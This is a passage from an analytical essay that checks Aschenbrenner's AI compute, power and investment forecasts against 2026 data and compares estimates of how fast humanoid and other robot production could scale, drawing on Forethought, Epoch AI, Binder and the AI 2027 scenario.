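| World AI investment in the year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Electricity for AI worldwide, % of US output | 1–2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

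The cluster's power grows tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months. Investment doubles roughly every year. Aschenbrenner described all these figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

He also expected American electricity output, which had grown by barely 5 per cent in a decade, to grow by tens of per cent before 2030. He argued that natural gas could supply the power. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, would need ten months to drill the 1,200 wells for a 100 GW cluster, and a gas power station takes about two years to build. He put the cost of the power stations at about $100 billion and admitted that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling. But he didn't estimate how many turbines the world's factories can make in a year, although the date depends on it.

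Aschenbrenner thought AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 would be dramatic but not unprecedented. It would be about 3 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Between 1841 and 1850, British railway companies invested a total equal to about 40 per cent of one year's GDP. During the Second World War, Britain and Japan each borrowed over 100 per cent of GDP and the United States over 60 per cent.

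Those percentages are not directly comparable. The railway figure covers ten years, so it comes to about 4 per cent a year. The wartime figures are totals for a whole war and include only borrowing, not what governments paid for with taxes. American war spending was 54 per cent of net national product in 1944 alone. The 3 per cent figure is the whole world's AI investment divided by the GDP of one country.

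### Capital spending as a share of GDP

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Fortune). These plans total up to $740 billion, 80 per cent more than in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 14 months.

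American GDP was $30.77 trillion in 2025, the sum of the quarters in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* series. It has been growing at a little over 6 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, according to FRED and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so it should be about $32.7 trillion in 2026. The four firms' spending rises from 1.3 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 2.3 per cent in 2026.

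This share's numerator is wrong for measuring American AI investment, because it includes data centres in other countries and Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out all companies except the big firms. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this by adding other firms, subtracting what the big firms were already spending in 2022, and using announced locations to estimate where the money goes. It arrives at $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States.

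Two other estimates use the national accounts instead of company reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts data-centre construction, networking equipment and computer spending above its earlier trend. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts all business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings.

| Spending | Period | % of US GDP |
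|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms, worldwide | 2025 | 1.3 |
| Four largest firms, worldwide | 2026 (plans) | 2.3 |
| The same four and SpaceX | 2026 (plans) | 2.5 |
| AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs) | 2026 | 1.8 |
| Data-centre investment (Epoch AI) | January–March 2026 | 1.4 |
| Computers, telecoms equipment, data-centre buildings (Klein) | July–September 2026 | 2.5 |

Klein's figure includes ordinary office computers. The same category averaged 1.3 per cent of GDP from 2009 to 2024, so the boom has added about 1.2 percentage points. Goldman Sachs's 1.8 per cent is probably the best single figure for 2026, though it depends on the assumption that nearly all the growth in big firms' spending since 2022 was for AI.

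Even that figure overstates how much American industry has shifted towards AI, because many of the servers come from abroad. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. On that basis, his later estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt includes about $28 billion for equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply. If the owner imports all the equipment, investment rises by $41 billion, but GDP rises by only $13 billion, because the national accounts subtract imports.

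This is the same difference as between the resources Britain used in the war and those it supplied at home. If American buyers imported every server, the share supplied at home would be about 0.6 per cent of GDP instead of 1.8. The true figure must be higher because some of the equipment is American, but Epoch AI finds that growth in computer spending since mid-2023 closely tracks net imports of AI chips and servers.

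### Railways, housing and the war economy

Van Nieuwerburgh gives average shares of American GDP for four earlier booms, and *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives two peaks. The British figure comes from Aschenbrenner.

| Boom | % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| American telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8 (peak 1.2) |
| Electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways, 1956–73 | 1.6 |
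| AI in the United States, 2026 | 1.8 |
| American railways, 1865–90 | 2.4 |
| British railways, 1841–50 | about 4 |
| American housing, 2005 | 6.6 (peak) |
| American war spending, 1942 | 31 |

The older figures are imprecise. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) includes a chart that puts the peak of electrification at 0.5 per cent, less than half of Van Nieuwerburgh's twenty-year average, so the two figures must measure different things. Estimates for American railways are closer to each other. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts the boom of the 1870s at 2 to 3 per cent.

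AI investment in 2026 is therefore large for a peacetime boom but still below that of the American railways, though it may not stay below it. Goldman Sachs forecasts 2.8 per cent for 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft projected an average of 2.8 per cent for 2025 to 2032, and his September version raised it to 3.6 per cent. Both of his projections assume that developers complete an enormous pipeline of planned sites.

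The four firms' spending rose by one percentage point of GDP in a year, far less than the 26-point rise in war's share of American net product between 1941 and 1942.

### From cleared ground to a gigawatt

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three events at each large American site: the start of land clearing or construction, the first operation, and the day the whole site can draw 1 GW. By the first of these dates, the owner has already found land, arranged power and often ordered chips, so the measured build time leaves out that preparation. When Epoch AI has no better evidence for the date of first operation, it assumes that operation began 150 days after a building got its roof.

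Epoch AI found in November 2025 that AI data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts. The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, is a better guide to building on open land. The developer, Crusoe, started construction in June 2024 and announced in September 2025, 15 months later, that the first buildings were running. By July 2026, after 25 months, the site's computers could draw 824 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI. Cooling and other equipment typically add about a fifth, so the whole site could probably draw about 990 MW, still short of the 1,200 MW that Crusoe had planned. Ford's Willow Run plant took at most 14 months from ground-breaking to its first bomber and about three years to reach its promised production rate.

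Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was much faster. xAI says it built the data centre in 122 days, but it did so inside a former Electrolux factory and used mobile gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. The 122 days exclude the years someone else spent putting up the building. Colossus 2 also began with an existing warehouse and relied on gas turbines. If the 12 months xAI projected for it ended in February 2026, the site was at most 17 months old that July, when it was the largest in the world. These cases show how much time a builder can save by not waiting for a new building or a grid connection, but not how quickly a country could do the same at fifty sites, because the supply of suitable empty factories and spare turbines is limited.

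Even short-range forecasts slipped. Epoch AI's dates from November 2025 can be checked against its figures for the following July.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW (2026) | Computing power in July 2026, MW | Whole site, MW (computing power plus a fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | January | 1,037 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February | 1,246 | 1,500 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | May | 676 | 810 |
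| Abilene, Texas | July | 824 | 990 |

Two of the four data centres had clearly passed 1 GW, Abilene was at about 1 GW, and Meta's Prometheus was late. A reporter for The Information who toured sites around the country also found that power was arriving much more slowly than the announcements had suggested.

### How the forecasts are doing

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 have mostly held, but his investment forecast was too low. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI that year, while Goldman Sachs puts the figure at $1 trillion, the level he had forecast for 2027.

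He was right that the largest site would reach about 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI dates the first site with 100,000 H100 equivalents to September 2024, which matches his table. It finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. At that rate, the record would have reached a million H100 equivalents in about August 2026. But Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre even if no network joins them, so the largest site isn't necessarily one training cluster.

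According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, compared with seven for computing. Each watt therefore supports more computing than before, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed a constant one kilowatt per H100 equivalent. If both trends continue, the largest site will have ten million H100 equivalents in the summer of 2028, on schedule, but will not reach 10 GW until about January 2029 or 100 GW until the autumn of 2031.

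He put AI's total electricity use in 2026 at 5 per cent of American electricity generation, or an average of about 24 GW. Epoch AI's estimate of "tens of gigawatts" worldwide is consistent with that, but it is too vague to test his figure well.

It is too early to judge the forecast that American electricity output would grow by tens of per cent. In March 2026 the United States had about 36 GW of data centres under construction. Running them all continuously at full power would use about 7 per cent of Aschenbrenner's baseline output. The 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 would use 38 per cent, which is the right order of magnitude but two years later than forecast.

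The forecast of $8 trillion for 2030 looks much less likely. If the United States kept its present share of world AI investment and its GDP grew by 5 per cent a year, American AI investment would be about 12 per cent of GDP. That is nearly twice the peak of the housing boom and close to the share the country spent on war in 1941, which was 14 per cent of net product or about 11 per cent of gross. World AI investment would also have to double three times in four years, from $1 trillion. Companies are already finding it harder to pay, and they cannot raise taxes as a wartime government could. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest spenders' investment to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

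*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard, similarly found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

### Fewer phones and computers

Falling civilian output together with rising civilian prices is better evidence than spending alone that the build-out is taking resources from civilian goods. An economy with slack, like the American one in 1941, can spend more on a build-out and still make more civilian goods.

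Memory chips show this pattern. The market research firm IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's available memory capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC expects shipments of personal computers to fall by 13.9 per cent to 255 million in 2026, and then to 227 million in 2027 (TechSpot, 2026, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*). Phone shipments are forecast to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and 12.6 per cent in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

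The average price of a phone is due to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and 16.5 per cent in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same forecast. Prices would probably have fallen if people had simply lost interest in new phones. On these forecasts, buyers will spend about 13 per cent more in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25 per cent fewer phones. As with Soviet weapons, spending and volume give opposite impressions when prices change this much.

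The poorest buyers lose the most. IDC expects shipments of low-priced phones to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That is a drop of 353 million, while total shipments fall by 314 million, so shipments of more expensive phones would rise slightly. Part of that shift is only reclassification, because the same phone can leave the low-priced category when its price rises.

IDC's figures are forecasts, and they have changed. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for the year than the 14 per cent IDC now gives. The half of memory capacity that AI has locked up was not all taken from phones, since data centres were buying memory before the boom and memory makers have been adding capacity.

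Still, this is real displacement, and it happened without a government order because data-centre owners outbid phone makers. The cost falls on buyers worldwide, so it would not show up in a measure of how far the American economy alone has mobilized. The displacement is also narrow. Van Nieuwerburgh's projections and IDC's phone figures show no sign of a general shift of workers out of civilian industry like the one in 1942.

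Aschenbrenner named memory as one of the main short-term limits on AI chips, but he thought it would be comparatively easy to expand. IDC does not expect memory supplies to ease before the second half of 2028.

### Evidence for weapons and robots

Building a data centre is more like building a munitions plant than making munitions. American spending on factory construction doubled every 11 or 12 months between 1940 and 1942, and the four technology firms' spending is doubling every 14 months. Private companies in peacetime have come close to the wartime growth rate for construction. But wartime factory construction took a much larger share of the economy, about 8 per cent of the national income that Robert Nathan forecast for 1942.

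In the war, munitions output peaked 15 to 18 months after construction did, because firms had to get their new plants running properly. A data centre skips most of this start-up stage, because its owner buys finished servers and can switch on one building while the next is going up. The racks are also nearly identical, so the builder repeats the same work. A new robot factory would have to go through the start-up stage, and a missile plant with hundreds of suppliers would take even longer.

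Money and confidence partly explain why data centres have expanded faster than shell output, which took about 36 months to double. Unlike the missile makers, who fear losing their contracts, technology firms have built ahead of their revenue because they expect customers to come. This supports Loidolt's view that orders matter more than complexity, and suggests that a government could considerably speed up the construction of robot or weapons factories by offering firm contracts on the same scale.

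It could do less about shared inputs such as memory chips. Robots need them, and so would the data centres running the AI that directed the robots. A robot programme would therefore start by competing for supplies that phone makers are already losing.

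## Forethought and Epoch AI: how fast robot production could grow

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so a state that wanted millions would first have to build most of the industry. Two research groups have estimated how fast that industry could grow. Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could change society, assumes that AI directs the work and that robots eventually do it, while Epoch AI assumes that people do the engineering, management and factory work throughout.

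### Robot output in 2025

Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the output of five kinds of robot and its recent growth.

| | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25, months |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 |

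The humanoid growth rate is the highest and the least reliable. Denain and Rivière call it probably anomalous, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity and few for work. A tiny starting number also inflates growth, as it did at the American firm Figure AI. Barrientos reports in *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* that the firm went from one robot a day to one an hour in under four months. That is a 24-fold rise, or a doubling time of less than four weeks, yet the firm was making only 55 robots a week. Robotic arms, which factories have bought for decades, are a less optimistic guide. Deloitte puts sales of industrial robots at roughly 500,000 a year, with no growth since 2021.

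### Dividing capital by what it produces

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar presented Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) as a rough research note. They wanted to know how long factories, machines and infrastructure would take to produce as much again once AI controlled them. Their first method uses figures for the whole of American manufacturing:

doubling time = value of capital / value added per year = $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion = 2.1 years

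(The note misprints both amounts as billions and turns the formula upside down, but its worked example is right.)

They then lengthen the doubling time slightly, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Labour accounts for very roughly half of costs, but they expect robots to be cheaper than people, and they expect the gains from round-the-clock working to outweigh whatever labour cost remains. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

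The starting figure of 2.1 years is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that new machines produce nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If owners put each new machine to work immediately, capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years (ln 2 / 0.48). The figure is too optimistic in other respects. American manufacturing includes plants that make breakfast cereal and medicines, which can't make machine tools. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the power stations, mines and railways that supply the factories and would have to grow with them.

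Round-the-clock working would also help some industries far more than others, as the Census Bureau's figures for leather makers and oil refiners suggested.

Forethought's estimate therefore depends mostly on the factor of two to four for AI management, which is its own judgement. Without that factor, the doubling time stays near two years, which is about how fast solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar give a first doubling time "on the order of a year" in their main text but conclude with "a few years" in their appendix.

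### What a robot earns and what it costs

Forethought's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the price of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could do three times as much work, and directing it as well as the most productive people could double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would earn enough to buy another in five months.

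That price assumes that the robot maker can spread the cost of its factory over many years, perhaps ten. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to repay their cost in one year, so each robot has to cover ten times as much of it. The argument amounts to an equation, where T is the doubling time in years and f is the share of the robot's price that pays for plant:

240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f / T)

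T is five months if plant makes up none of the price, 10 months if it makes up a tenth, 15 months if it makes up three-tenths, and about two years if it makes up the whole price. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years. They then halve this because they assume that half the price pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

They give this method less weight than the first, and it relies on two weak assumptions. It values a robot's work at present wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. It also assumes that a robot lasts at least the five months it would need to earn the price of a copy.

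### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise tenfold even before robots take over the work. AI could watch people through cameras and sensors, advise each of them as they work, and coordinate whole projects. They estimate that individual workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple firms' productivity, and office workers who had lost their jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these effects gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten.

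Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found much less room for better management. According to the third part of his *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50 per cent more than average from the same inputs. Management, research, computing and education together explain about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. Closing a third of the 50 per cent gap would raise output by about 17 per cent rather than triple it.

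Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* disputed the other factors. One pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce could not double quickly. If it stayed the same size and management added 17 per cent, the total gain would be about 2.3-fold. David Manheim argued that the gain from AI could be larger, because a few workers may be many times better than the rest and AI could bring others up to their level.

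Wartime experience suggests the lower figure is more realistic for the first few years. American aircraft workers raised output per head about 2.6-fold in three years, with the help of new assembly lines. Making ten times as many finished goods would also take roughly ten times as much steel, copper and electricity, however well AI directed the assembly workers.

### What earlier shocks did to growth

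Denain and Rivière avoid most of these guesses by using historical cases. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work, making demand almost unlimited, and look for earlier cases in which a shock forced factories to expand. For each case they compare the annual multiplier before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After / before | Doubling time after, months |
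|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
| World production of small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |

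They conclude that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the highest ratio, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. They apply the range to current trends and get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

The drone row probably doesn't measure what its label suggests, because its multiplier of 1.32 is close to the growth of all drones in their first table, and attack drones alone grew much faster. *Industrial scaling*, a page on a personal website, puts Ukrainian drone output at a few thousand in 2022, over two million in 2024 and four million in 2025. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, output grew about 26-fold a year until 2024 and then doubled. The 26-fold rate reflects how few drones Ukraine made in 2022 more than how fast its workshops can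 expand.

The figure for American tanks has the same problem. Tank production rose 95-fold between 1940 and 1943, an annual multiplier of 4.6, which is very close to the figure in the table. The shell figure depends on which years it covers, because American shell output stalled after the summer of 2024. From the invasion to March 2026, the annual multiplier for shells was only 1.26.

Production rose in all six cases. Adding cases where output did not grow, such as German munitions in 1941 or American Stingers after 2022, would lower the bottom of the range towards 1, which means no acceleration.

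It is also unclear whether a shock should scale every product's annual growth multiplier by the same factor. Output of robotic arms grows by about 9 per cent a year, a multiplier of 1.09. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.52, or growth of 52 per cent a year, which is nearly six times as fast. For four-legged robots, the same factor raises growth from about 130 to 220 per cent a year, which is less than twice as fast.

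The humanoid projection depends even more on the starting trend. Denain and Rivière suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. Under the historical range, annual output then reaches 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. But even without the shock, output would rise 16-fold over those three years at that doubling rate, to 3.2 million. If output were doubling every 18 months instead, the same shock would raise it to only about 2 to 9 million.

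### Factories and gears

The time needed to build or retool a factory sets a minimum delay. Denain and Rivière think a new factory could take 6 to 9 months in China if money were no object, though 10 to 12 months is usual there and two years or more is usual in most Western countries. Retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their best example of speed is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from ground-breaking to trial production in 8 months. Trial production is close to the first unit, however, and at Willow Run more than half of the time it took to reach the promised rate came after the first bomber.

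Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space needed from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American firm Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume 60 per cent of that output, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is similar to a car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, some 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. American aircraft factories added more floor space than that between 1940 and 1943, so the building work has a precedent.

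The estimate depends on a production target that RoboFab is far from reaching. RoboFab makes about 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that output per square foot, making ten million a year would take between 1.4 and 4.7 billion square feet. A new plant that is still ramping up is a poor guide to a mature one, but the estimate relies heavily on the ramp-up going well.

Component supply also limits robot production. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful, and a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras the world makes. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor turn a heavy joint slowly and with force.

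| Part | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year if they took the whole supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The next limits, on torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, come at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

The ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times current output. It reflects what reducer makers sell now, so it could rise if they expand. It could also be too high, because other machines need these gears and the calculation assumes a robot with simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 motor-driven joints in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the ceiling would fall to about 210,000.

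Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They argue that making reducers requires no clean rooms and far less precision than making computer chips, and that Chinese makers are already expanding aggressively. The article's tables omit memory chips, which data centres are already buying in enormous quantities.

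Putting factories and components together, they give these yearly rates of production for the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

| Million a year | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | over 15 (only if things go unusually well) |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 (plausible, but near the limit of reducer supply) |
| Drones | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 (hard, because of propellers) |

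The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from history alone because builders would spend much of 2028 creating capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

### Robots building robots

Forethought's argument depends on robots building factories and more robots, a possibility that Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. Denain and Rivière expect robot labor to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

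Binder modelled it in more detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). He argues that there is little point today in building many more factories, because nobody would be free to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, owners could reinvest most of the output. The limit on growth would then be how fast the machines, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves.

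He calculates that limit from input–output tables, official statistics that record what each industry buys from every other. With a single industry, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (1 − a) / k − d

Here a is the value of materials used for each dollar of output, k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is 0.8 and d is 0.06, the growth rate is 0.565 a year and the doubling time is 1.2 years. Binder does this for 398 industries at once, so the calculation includes inputs such as the electricity used to make the steel for machine tools. This addresses one of the weaknesses in Forethought's simple division.

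The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following results, using American production methods of 2017 and robots that cost $30,000 each.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their present hours | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| The same, with higher mining and energy costs and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
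| The same, with part of output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Slow construction would not change the result much. Even if buildings came into use two years after the investment and equipment half a year after, emergency working would still give a doubling time of 1.5 years.

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. For mobilization, the time needed to build such an economy matters more. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy, assumes full automation from the first day, and finds that energy output can't double within two years even if owners reinvest everything they can. With half of output saved and an average construction delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so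 little of them relative to what rapid growth would need. Power generation takes longer to double because it is already large and uses a lot of capital.

Binder also tested scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines, and found that it sped up the growth of energy output by a few months at most. Most of the useful capital is already being used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. This is weaker evidence about robots than about electricity, because a car plant is a poor source of parts for a power station but a fairly good place to assemble humanoid robots.

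His model reaches 20 million robots in about its fourth year, and he finds Epoch AI's similar figures reassuring. The agreement is only a rough check, because his figure is the total number of robots in existence, while Epoch AI's is annual production. Epoch AI also assumes human workers, whereas he assumes none.

A user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The model is a planner's optimum in which every industry expands in the right order. The War Production Board tried to arrange this in 1942 and often failed. The model also assumes average construction delays of 0.3 to 0.5 years, much shorter than the gap between peak construction and peak output in wartime America. Superintelligent planners might do better, but the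 model assumes this rather than showing it.

### Arguments for much faster growth

Both Forethought and Binder think growth would speed up. In the third part of his series, Binder assumes the automated economy can change its production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from removing offices and other things that only human workers need. More comes from using old techniques. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less capital per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap.

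Forethought relies on learning instead. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the cost records of other industries that robot numbers would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, robot numbers would be 8 times as high after 3 years, 64 times after 4.5 years and 512 times after 5.25 years. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration before then.

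They suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also says that infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

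Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double that fast, but calls it weak evidence about machines. It prefers Binder's attempt to work out a specific design. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can keep growing. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks if robot labour were abundant. This is better evidence than a fruit fly, but it covers only energy, and an economy also has to reproduce its robots and chip factories.

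None of these arguments implies that the first doubling would be short. They describe an industry that already has plenty of capable robots, while a state beginning to mobilize would have very few.

### The case for 10 to 20 years

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, discuss when AI could maintain and expand its own industry without people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

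Lee's estimate is compatible with fast growth. If his period begins with 1,000 robots, reaching 100 million in 10 to 20 years means a doubling time of 7 to 14 months, and reaching a billion means 6 to 12 months. Those rates are close to the wartime ones in Epoch AI's table. Lee agrees that manufacturing progress is very predictable once scale-up has begun. He mainly disagrees about the starting point, because he thinks today's humanoids are not yet the product that would need to scale.

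His two reasons are that robots can't match the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine force control, and that they break down too often. Cotra thinks poor control software is a bigger obstacle than poor bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful at once, and the thousands of humanoids that factories already make each year would count as the start of the trend.

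Breakdowns matter for any forecast that counts robots produced. Once output is steady, the number of robots in service is roughly yearly output multiplied by average working life in years. Making ten million humanoids a year would sustain a workforce of 50 million if each lasted five years, but only 5 million if each lasted six months. Repairs would extend their lives but use some of the scarce gears and motors needed for new robots.

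Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. The Stinger production line similarly lost much of its expertise when its workers retired. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error in a factory uses materials and machine time, so faster thinking would shorten only part of it.

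## AI 2027: a million robots a month by the end of 2028

Denain and Rivière thought that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, human managers and workers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. This happens two years sooner because superintelligence manages the work, and Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that it would convert industry about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War.

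### Two versions of the conversion

The scenario splits into two endings in autumn 2027, and both include a conversion of industry. In the race ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI acts as central planner and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs to AI work in the zones for very high pay, and the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building a factory. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, and the rest into weapons and consumer goods. By the end of the year "they are producing a million new robots per month", where "they" could mean the two countries together or each of them.

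In the slowdown ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain pauses to build a safer AI, yet its robots arrive sooner. It starts buying car factories in February 2028. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that converting a tenth of the country's car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. Forecasters in this ending expect output of all the new kinds of robot to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

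The figure of 100,000 assumes that a factory makes one robot in place of each car, which is probably cautious because robots are much lighter. British aircraft give a rough idea of how work varies with weight. A Stirling bomber weighed eleven times as much as a Spitfire but took five times as many hours to build. If the same relation held between a two-ton car and a 100-kilogram robot, the car would take about 7.5 times as much work, and a tenth of American car factories could make 750,000 robots a month. The true number could be much lower, because a humanoid has dozens of motor-driven joints, which cars lack. Still, the scenario needs a plausible amount of factory space, and its speed would be harder to achieve.

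### Where the factor of five comes from

In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the conversion in the story is "about 5x faster" than the wartime one. They call this a reasonable guess, allowing for bottlenecks and assuming a million superintelligences organize the work, but say they are very uncertain. They don't derive the number from wartime data.

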